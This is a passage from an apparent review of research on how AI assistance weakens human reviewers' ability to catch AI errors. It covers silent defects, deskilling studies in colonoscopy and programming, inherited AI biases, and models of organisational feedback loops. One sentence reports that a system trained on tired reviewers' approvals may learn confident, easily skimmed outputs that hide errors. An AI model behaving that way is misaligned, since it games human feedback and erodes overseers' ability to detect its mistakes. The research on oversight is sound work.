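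Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the advanced group had only seven people. Feedback may also help. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, but practice could account for some of that increase, and their confidence hardly changed.

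The experiment also suggests that a single success by the agent is enough to undo most of the caution that a failure creates. When a silent defect came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, programmers fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### How an average hides lost corrections

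*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI assistance makes people better at judging AI-related problems. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe. Other items tested factual or cultural knowledge. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

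One group of raters worked unaided. Another saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. In the third condition, Google's Gemini split the problem into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident of and left the rest to the rater.

On average, assistance seemed to make little difference. Accuracy was 62.5 percent unaided, 61.7 percent with candidate answers and 64.5 percent with divided problems. But the results differed by whether the model, answering alone, got the item right. On items that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7 percent unaided and 20.6 percent with candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2 percent unaided and 21.8 percent with divided problems. On items that the model got right, human accuracy was 7.3 and 11.5 points higher with assistance.

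The two changes nearly cancel. For every 1,000 items, the figures for Sonnet work out as follows:

| Correct human answers | Sonnet right (653 items) | Sonnet wrong (347 items) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The total differs by only 8, but the raters who saw candidate answers made 71 useful corrections rather than 127, or 44 percent fewer. In an organisation that follows the AI by default, a reviewer can improve the outcome only through such corrections, on the 347 items the AI gets wrong. The average is even more misleading with Gemini. The raters gained about 73 correct answers per 1,000 where the model was right and lost about 53 where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy rose even though they corrected fewer of its errors.

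Showing people alternatives did not solve the problem. On deception items where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11 percent of the time, although they could not see which one Sonnet preferred. In one case, an assistant had given a user a statistic that applied only to men and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called the denial deceptive, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it honest, even though the candidates included the correct reading.

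These comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the differences, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions in separate online studies and have no record showing that they assigned people at random. The raters were online workers paid $15 for a session of about an hour, and professionals checking their own field might resist wrong advice better. "Model wrong" means that the model got the item wrong when it answered alone, and the advice a rater saw could differ from that answer. On two of the eight item sets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted, so poor advice may explain some of the losses there.

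### What human judgement still adds

Assistance did help where the model was right. For example, both methods were associated with gains of more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. A hospital or bank whose AI is right on nearly every case might reasonably accept reviewers correcting fewer of its errors in return for such gains, if the errors they miss do little harm.

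The study also gives a reason to keep people involved, because unaided people were about as accurate as the models but made different mistakes. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, while the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60. A correlation of 1 would mean that two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 that their errors were unrelated. A second model is therefore a less independent check on the first than a group of people would be, at least on these items.

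Someone who always knew whether to take Sonnet's answer or the unaided group's would have been right on 78.0 percent of items, against 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. Nobody has that knowledge, so the researchers tried rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on each side's confidence. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The potential gain of almost 13 points also comes entirely from people who worked without the AI, and a reviewer who uses it every day may not keep the ability to answer well without it.

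## Whether using AI weakens people's unaided skill

Someone who has worked with AI for years may check it badly even when they try hard, because they can no longer do the task well alone, or never could. The evidence that AI use has this effect is stronger for people still learning a task than for experts.

### Disuse, missed learning and learned mistakes

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* says clinicians lose skill through disuse, because automation leaves them less independent practice. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes newcomers who never acquire the skill as a more awkward problem for employers. People can also learn from an AI, and may pick up its mistakes. Working with it regularly doesn't prevent this and may even cause it, because each case gives them another chance to learn from it.

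These losses show up differently in tests. Suppose a program that reads CT scans tends to miss one kind of small bleed. A radiologist who is out of practice will miss more bleeds of all kinds when reading alone, and so will a trainee who never learned to read unmarked scans. A radiologist who has picked up the program's mistake may read every other scan well but confidently call scans with that kind of bleed normal. That radiologist could easily pass a general test of unaided reading.

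### A fall in detection in Poland

The main evidence that AI weakens experts' unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did many procedures unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided procedures from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

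The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before the software was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Even with the software on, the doctors detected adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 procedures, compared with 28.4 percent before the software was introduced, although this smaller drop could be due to chance. Either the software made up for only half of what the doctors had lost, or something else lowered detection whether or not the software was on. In randomised trials, similar software has raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average.

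A change in the patients might explain the fall in detection. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen with or without AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the procedure was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The study also had no comparison clinic that went without AI. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if ordinary months followed unusually good ones.

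Fading skill is also an odd explanation for such a quick change. In the three months after the start-up period, the doctors averaged about 39 diagnostic procedures with AI and 34 without it, so they were still getting regular practice without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. They make this point to rule out an unrelated drift over time, but it is also a reason to doubt rapid deskilling. They propose a mechanism closer to inattention, in which doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That could happen within weeks.

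In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. This would be harmless as long as the clinic preserved the skills it needs when the software fails or misleads. The study can't confirm this because it didn't measure any of the tasks the doctors might have turned to. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

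If the decline is real, it also affects how researchers measure the benefit of AI. In the later period, detection was 22.4 percent without the software and 25.3 percent with it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. But detection with the software was still 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. When a trial compares aided and unaided procedures by the same doctors, the measured benefit may therefore be the recovery of a loss that the software caused.

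### No lasting change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether an effect of using AI remains after the AI is removed. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

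The six experienced doctors, who had each already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of procedures before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent afterwards. None of these differences is statistically significant. From beginning to end, the rate rose for three doctors and fell for the other three.

The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Most of the overall rise from 31.9 to 36.3 percent reflects a change in who did the procedures. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase, and doctors with higher rates did most of the rest. If every doctor had kept their starting rate, the group's average would still have risen to 35.8 percent. These doctors were also still learning, and the final phase came about 17 months after the first, so ordinary improvement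 could have hidden some loss of skill.

### Why the two studies may not conflict

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| What counted | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When the later procedures took place | On days without AI, while AI was in use on other days | After AI had gone |
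| Detection | 28.4% → 22.4% | 28.3% → 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The odds of finding something are the number of procedures with a find divided by the number without one. A rate of 28.4 percent gives odds of 28.4/71.6, or about 0.40. Multiplying by the Polish odds ratio of 0.69 gives 0.27, which corresponds to a rate of 21.5 percent. Starting from the same 28.4 percent, the two intervals translate as follows:

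| | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 21.5% | 17.4% to 26.1% |
| Norway | 26.9% | 23.2% to 30.8% |

The ranges overlap between about 23 and 26 percent, so a true loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both studies. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide between the two odds ratios about 7 percent of the time. The Norwegian figure is not adjusted for differences between patients, but this hardly affects the comparison, since the unadjusted Polish odds ratio is 0.70.

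The difference may also be real, because the studies measured different things. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure after AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062), so the fall seems to be in less dangerous growths. Many of those may be smaller than 5 mm, and the Norwegian measure excludes polyps that small. The Norwegian doctors also judged size by eye, which is imprecise.

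The timing matters more for anyone who relies on doctors as a check. A doctor who will have AI again tomorrow may search less carefully today, then recover once the AI is gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues suggest for this reason that deskilling may be temporary. A hospital whose AI breaks down for a day is in the same situation as the doctors in the Polish study, so we can learn little from the Norwegian result about how its doctors would cope.

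Neither study had a comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI. Budzyń and colleagues therefore cannot rule out a change in patients or working conditions as the explanation for their result, and Pedersen and colleagues cannot rule out a modest loss of skill hidden by other changes. The Norwegian doctors also averaged only about 134 procedures with AI, so the study doesn't show what happens after thousands.

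Longer observation has been reassuring so far. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen's team discusses, followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and saw no decline in unaided detection. Doctors with high detection rates even improved faster. An editorial on that work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may get better over three years for many reasons.

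In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) concluded that the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning does not establish how large or lasting such harms are. The review's nine main studies include the Polish one but not the Norwegian trial, which would have further weakened the case for lasting harm.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and research on them suggests that some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out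 the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Checking an AI is much more like recognising a failed instrument than holding a steady course, so a pilot who lands smoothly by hand in a test has not shown that they would notice the autopilot working from wrong data. The study is small and lacks measurements of the same pilots from before they used automation. Aviation studies also disagree on whether manual skill survives automation. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study as evidence that excessive automation had diminished manual skill.

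### Learning a task with AI at hand

Experiments on learners give clearer results, partly because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python code library none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

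The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those who had not, or about 0.74 standard deviations. They were not significantly faster, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors people met during the tasks. The typical participant without AI met three and had to resolve them alone, while the typical participant with AI met one.

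How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
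| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking for explanations causes learning. Programmers who were more eager to learn may have asked more questions. Still, the people in the first and last rows both let the AI write their code, and a manager who looked only at the finished code might not be able to tell them apart.

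More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better on average at every level of experience, so long experience doesn't remove the problem when the task is new, as it often is in software.

The experiment lasted about an hour and participants took the test immediately afterwards, so it does not show whether the gap would persist or whether people would catch up on the job. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, because agents need less human involvement, but they did not test this. In their two pilot studies, 35 and 25 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings in the second. An employer who measures unaided skill with an unsupervised online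 test may have the same problem.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a much larger experiment, which gave nearly a thousand school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The experiment ran at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The sessions reviewed topics the students had already covered in class (working paper, *Generative AI can harm learning*).

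One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version with instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group had only textbooks and notes.

| Compared with the control group | Grades in practice, with AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

Bastani and colleagues found that students with the ordinary chatbot tried to rely on it instead of working through problems themselves. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have concluded that it was helping. The results for the guided tutor show that the harm depends on the tool's design. But even a 127 percent improvement in practice did not lead to better results once the AI was removed, so good performance with AI reveals little about what someone has learned.

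In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said they read documentation less often when they used AI. Their answers also suggest that they learn fewer programming languages, or learn them less thoroughly. The survey did not test anyone's skill, and some of that knowledge may no longer be worth having. But reviewing AI-written code in a language one barely knows is still risky, since the programmers in the coding-agent experiment often looked at the finished code and missed its faults.

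### Repeating the AI's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed that people can also pick up a specific error from an AI and keep making it when they work without the AI. Such an error may be harder to detect than poor learning, which a test might reveal.

Participants looked at images of fictitious tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. They used a simple rule about which colour was more common to decide whether each sample showed a disease. In one experiment, 100 of 199 online volunteers saw an AI's recommendation beside each of the first 60 samples. The AI was right about 50 of them and wrong about the ten that had 40 percent dark cells. Everyone then classified another 25 samples without AI.

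| Share of the 40/60 samples misclassified | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Group that started with AI | 35% | 18% |
| Group that never had AI | 6% | 5% |

After the AI was removed, the people who had used it still made more than three times as many errors on these samples as the other group. They made almost no errors on the remaining samples. Across all samples that had a correct answer, their unaided accuracy was about 94 percent, compared with 98 percent for the other group. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy might see nothing to worry about.

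The error also spread to new cases. Five of the last 25 samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. On average, people who had worked with the AI gave the answer that matched its bias for 2.91 of these five samples, compared with 2.15 in the other group.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again after they lose the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from it. A further experiment with 197 people supports the second explanation. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37 percent of the affected samples with it and 33 percent without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. Another group began alone and misclassified only 7 percent, but this rose to 37 percent after the AI was switched on. Having just done the task correctly did not obviously protect them. About 81 percent of participants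 in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

Vicente and Matute found the effect again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), where 175 students did the task with a similarly biased AI. Those who received no information about its accuracy misclassified 29 percent of the affected samples with the AI and 19 percent after it was removed. They estimated its overall error rate at 22 percent, close to the true 17 percent, so they did not follow it out of a belief that it was perfect.

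Students who had read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong misclassified 13 percent of the affected samples while using the AI and 7 percent afterwards. The difference between the groups without the AI was not statistically significant in this experiment. Vicente and Matute conclude from three experiments that warnings reduce the bias people acquire. In the third, however, people who had AI support and a warning still made more errors than people who had worked alone.

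Using a different set of tasks, Glickman and Sharot independently found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. Professionals may be susceptible too. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong's team thought the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria, which could improve their decisions if the criteria were good.

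The tissue experiments used students and online volunteers who had learned the rule minutes earlier. A pathologist has years of training and sometimes learns the true diagnosis later, which should make a false rule harder to acquire and easier to drop. But professionals have less evidence to correct a false rule when they rarely learn the true answer, as with the rejected job applicants and the patients who never had a biopsy.

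### What nobody has followed over years

No study described here follows experts through years of work with an AI whose error nobody has noticed. The experiments that plant an error last minutes or hours and mostly involve people with little stake in the task. The colonoscopy studies involve experts, but they don't involve a specific, lasting software error that the researchers could trace in the doctors' own judgement.

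Companies now hold enormous quantities of records of how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that these records show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure skill formation, but not at the scale on which people now use AI. The paper concludes that neither kind of evidence can currently show whether AI is eroding learning at scale.

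If it used the usual measures, even a long colonoscopy study with a perfect control group would not show whether doctors were getting worse at finding the polyps that the software misses. The detection rate goes up by the same amount for these polyps as for those the software would have marked, so a doctor could keep a steady rate for years while this skill declined.

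## How hidden errors and fading skill feed each other

As reviewers lose skill, they catch fewer errors. The organisation then records fewer errors too, because an error is usually recorded only after somebody notices it. The record can therefore look better as the reviewers get worse, and managers who trust it may decide that the work needs even less review.

If the hospital's CT program does well in its first year, managers might expect radiologists to get through more scans with its help. The radiologists would then rarely search an unmarked scan from top to bottom, and with less practice they would catch fewer of the bleeds the program misses. The hospital's list of known program errors would get shorter, so managers might conclude that the program had improved and raise the target again.

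### Fewer recorded errors, more undetected ones

Suppose 2 percent of a system's outputs are wrong, and this never changes.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded errors | 160 | 80 |
| Recorded error rate | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 120 |

The recorded error rate halves while the number of undetected errors triples. The record would look the same if the system's error rate had fallen to 1 percent and reviewers still caught 80 percent of errors, but then only 20 errors per 10,000 outputs would go undetected, not 120. To tell the two situations apart, the organisation needs to know its reviewers' catch rate, which it can estimate by planting known errors.

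A loop like this doesn't necessarily drive the catch rate to zero. Suppose the catch rate falls by 10 percent, recorded errors fall with it, and managers respond with cuts that lower the catch rate by a further 5 percent. If each round is half the size of the one before, the catch rate settles about 19 percent below where it started. If the rounds don't shrink, it keeps falling. How far it falls depends on how strongly managers react to low error counts and how much skill reviewers lose as a result.

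The evidence for the loop is piecemeal. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that organisations that see work flowing smoothly have an incentive to raise quotas, which leaves people less time to verify it, but it offers no data on how often organisations do this. In a two-wave survey of knowledge workers, Subramanya and colleagues found that heavier users of generative AI were more dependent on it, and that more dependent people were more likely to feel their skills had declined. They propose that delegation, dependence and skill loss reinforce each other. However, *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out that the survey recorded how people perceived their skills and did not test those skills over time.

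The loop may also change the AI. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge AI agents partly by how often users disapprove. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired reviewers approve too easily, and that a system trained on those approvals can learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Its errors would then be harder to spot, even for a reviewer whose skill had not changed.

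### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Skill can decline even when managers do not misread the record. Gan and Gan model an organisation that foresees the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every mistake, yet still lets skill decline when its software gets better. Their example is a team that maintains a software service and uses an automated checker to help review changes. If the checker becomes unavailable, the staff have to find the errors themselves.

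The model divides the reviewers' evidence about an error into three parts:

d′² = baseline + human capability + checker

The baseline is how well people detect this kind of error without training in it. Human capability is what task-specific skill adds, and the last term is what the checker adds. The model sums the squares because d′² measures the precision of the evidence, and the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add. For example, averaging twice as many independent measurements doubles the precision of the average.

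In one of Gan and Gan's cases, the baseline is 0.25, human capability is 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. The total is 8.96, and d′ is its square root, 2.99. If the reviewers raise false alarms on 5 percent of correct outputs, z(hit rate) is 2.99 − 1.645, or about 1.35, which gives a hit rate of 91 percent. Without the checker, the total is 2.71, d′ is 1.65 and the hit rate is 50 percent.

More evidence of any kind brings diminishing returns in this model, so a good checker makes additional skill less useful. With the same baseline and false-alarm rate, raising human capability from 1 to 2 has these effects:

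| | Detection at capability 1 | Detection at capability 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |
| Weak checker (2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Strong checker (16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

The training costs the same in every row. An organisation that weighs this cost against the errors the training prevents will buy less training when it has the strong checker, unless it expects the checker to fail often.

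Gan and Gan prove that a better checker always reduces the value of additional skill when the limit on the false-alarm rate is above 2.28 percent. Under a stricter limit, reviewers need very strong evidence before they object. If their evidence seldom reaches that threshold, a better checker can bring it closer and make additional skill more valuable. At a limit of 1 percent, this exception applies when the combined evidence catches between about 4 and 28.5 percent of errors. It does not apply if the checker and the baseline evidence already catch at least half of the errors without any trained skill.

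The result also depends on how people and software work together. The formula assumes that their evidence is independent and that reviewers use both well. It does not cover a reviewer who defers to the software, or software whose output only an expert can interpret.

### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan tested how much this matters by simulating three organisations that differ only in their checkers. Each chooses how much routine work to keep as practice and how much training to provide, to minimise the combined cost of practice, training and undetected errors. After a long period without trouble, each organisation's checker stops working, and everyone knows it.

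| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Human capability | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Detection with checker | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 1 period | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| After 5 periods | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

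The best checker raises error detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. When it fails, the staff who relied on it catch only 21.5 percent of errors, not far above the 13 percent that people without task-specific training would catch. Staff at the organisation with the weakest checker still catch 75 percent when theirs fails. The gap between the two organisations narrows to about 6 points after ten periods because every organisation starts rebuilding skill at once.

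These figures all come from a simulation whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. In the model, staff lose 15 percent of their capability in each period without new practice or training, but a period has no specified length. If real reviewers took a year to lose that much, ten periods would be a decade.

Over a long simulated history in which the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest. By its own standards, then, it has not made a mistake. But its misses are concentrated in the periods without the checker, when it misses 41.3 percent of errors and the other organisation misses 23.0 percent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a burst of errors would do.

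The organisations in the table bear all the harm they cause. When Gan and Gan made the organisation with the middle checker bear only 30 percent of the harm, its human capability fell from 2.46 to 0.57, and detection at the start of an interruption fell from 50 to 23 percent. A company whose customers or patients suffer most of the damage from errors may therefore keep far less skill than those people would want.

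### A failure that nobody notices

Gan and Gan model a failure that the organisation recognises, so rebuilding begins immediately. If the checker stopped finding errors without anyone noticing, the organisation would have no reason to rebuild. Extending the model to this case is an inference, but judging by the numbers, the problem could be serious.

Suppose the organisation with the best checker handles 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. With the checker working, staff catch about 199 errors and miss one. If the checker stops helping without anyone noticing, and staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, they find 43 and miss 157. The recorded error rate then falls from about 2 percent to 0.4 percent, so the system's worst possible failure looks like a large improvement. Staff would also keep catching only about 21.5 percent of errors, instead of recovering to 71.5 percent over ten periods.

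Even 21.5 percent may be optimistic, because that figure applies to people who know they are working alone. When the checker fails silently, reviewers still see its reassuring output. The students in Lyell's prescribing experiment missed dangerous medicines more often when the software was faulty than when they had none.

Such a sudden fall in recorded errors might make somebody suspicious. A failure limited to one kind of error would be much harder to spot. If only 10 of the 200 errors were of that kind, the number caught would fall from 199 to 191, which could pass for ordinary variation. The missing thyroid reminders in Boston went unnoticed for years after a decline that was also unremarkable.

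### Why firms invest less in fallback skill

Economic models help explain which AI improvements lead firms to neglect human skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) distinguishes an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). In the model, a firm employs people who are less productive than the AI. Involving them more lowers output today but preserves the skill they will need if the AI fails later.

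In the simplest version, workers cannot change employers, and their future skill matters to the firm only when the AI fails. An additional unit of skill adds 0.1 units of expected output if the AI will fail 10 percent of the time, but only 0.01 if it will fail 1 percent of the time. The firm therefore invests less in skill when the AI will be more reliable. Greater future capability does not affect this investment, because how well the AI performs when it works does not change what a worker can do when it fails.

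In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a more informative checker reduces investment in skill even if it fails just as often. Their reviewers contribute evidence while the checker is working, and a better checker makes that evidence less valuable. This effect is absent from Singh's model because the workers there contribute no evidence while the checker is working. Gan and Gan's assumption seems more realistic for an organisation that uses people to check every output.

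A more reliable AI also gives workers fewer chances to practise. With the learning and forgetting rates that Singh and colleagues use in one example, a firm whose AI fails 45 percent of the time must route about 57 percent of the work through its workers to keep their skill steady. If the AI fails 5 percent of the time, the share rises to 92 percent. A firm with a more reliable AI would therefore have to do more to preserve its workers' skill, even though it has less reason to want it.

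If workers can leave, firms that pay similar wages may compete by offering jobs that build skill, especially to workers who are already highly skilled. In the model, a more capable AI strengthens this motive because workers can learn more from it, while a more reliable AI can either increase or decrease investment in skill.

A "failure" in this model is an occasion when the firm knows it can't leave the work to the AI. A confident wrong answer that nobody catches would count as a success. If the firm used its own error records to estimate how often its AI failed, it would invest too little in its workers' skill, and the shortfall would grow as they caught fewer errors. Workers also get practice when a failure is recognised, but not when an error goes undetected. Singh and colleagues do not model either effect.

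Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that a more proficient AI can lower productivity even before anyone loses skill. People put in less effort when the AI does more, which hurts productivity when the AI fails. If proficiency rises but reliability stays the same, this loss can outweigh the gain.

### Years of good figures before the loss

The costs of lost skill may also arrive too late to influence the person who decides. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker whose skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. If the worker uses AI at intensity *u*, on a scale from 0 to 1, skill eventually settles at

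skill = full potential × (1 − *u*)

Someone who relies on AI for half of the work ends up with half of their potential skill. The worker's output depends on this skill and on the tool. The decision-maker chooses *u* to maximise the value of output over time, giving less weight to future output.

For a moderately useful tool that helps experts and novices equally, the best choice of *u* is 0.125 at the rates Caosun and Aral use in one of their figures. If the worker's output without AI starts at 1, it rises to about 1.11 when the tool is adopted, then declines as skill fades and settles at 0.98. Output stays above its original level for almost seven years. The early gains make adoption worthwhile even for someone who knows about the later loss.

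Caosun and Aral also compare a manager who expects to stay three years with a worker planning a ten-year career. In their example, the manager chooses almost twice as much AI use as the worker would, and the worker's skill settles at 75 percent of its potential instead of 86 percent. They call the result an augmentation trap if the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than they would have been without AI.

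Output figures cannot reveal the trap, because AI raises output at first whether its long-run effect is good or bad. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies this argument to whole organisations. In its model, managers see wage savings in every scenario, but the organisation's loss of adaptability does not appear in any account. Undetected errors would make output figures even more misleading, because the organisation would count faulty work as good.

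Loss of skill can correct itself or lead to further loss, depending on how the tool interacts with skill. If experts benefit much more from the tool than novices do, a worker who loses skill benefits less from it, uses it less and recovers through practice. If the tool mainly replaces skill, a worker who loses skill has more reason to use it and so loses more. When this second effect is strong enough, people who start above a certain skill level reach their full potential, while those who start below it lose their skill entirely.

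The self-correcting case assumes that someone notices when the worker gets less from the tool. A programmer who can no longer spot bad suggestions may think the suggestions have improved, and use the tool more. Hidden errors could therefore turn a self-correcting process into a self-reinforcing one, though Caosun and Aral do not examine this.

Their model also assumes that using AI always reduces skill, so it doesn't cover tools that teach. It tracks a single skill and leaves out new ones, such as designing larger systems, that a programmer might develop with the time saved.

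### When finding the error is not enough

An organisation that discovers a long-running error may not go back to working without the AI. Lambiotte (2026) shows why in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. In this model, people work either with or without AI and tend to copy colleagues who do better. Work by a fully skilled expert is worth 1. People who work without AI move towards that level, while those who use it gradually lose their skill.

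A group of experts adopts AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But at Lambiotte's default rates, a group that already relies on AI returns to unaided work only if that value drops below 0.32, because anyone who tries to go back starts with almost no skill and must relearn it before their results impress others. Between 0.32 and 1, both ways of working are stable, and the group's history determines which one it follows.

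Suppose that AI-assisted work is really worth 0.95 but undetected errors make it look like 1.05. The experts adopt it, although their own work was better. If the errors are discovered after everyone has lost their skill, the apparent value drops to 0.95, which is still far too high for them to return to working without AI. Lambiotte does not discuss hidden errors, but this inference follows from the two thresholds.

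A temporary advantage can have the same effect. In one set of simulations, Lambiotte temporarily doubled the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a 15-week advantage had no lasting effect in any run, while a 17-week advantage left every simulated group dependent on AI.

Faster relearning makes it easier for a group to return from dependence on AI. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the lower threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting affected how easily a group became dependent, but not this threshold. Groups with the same average skill and 70 percent of people using AI could end up in opposite states depending on who had the skill, because a unit of skill had about three times as much influence when it belonged to someone still working without AI.

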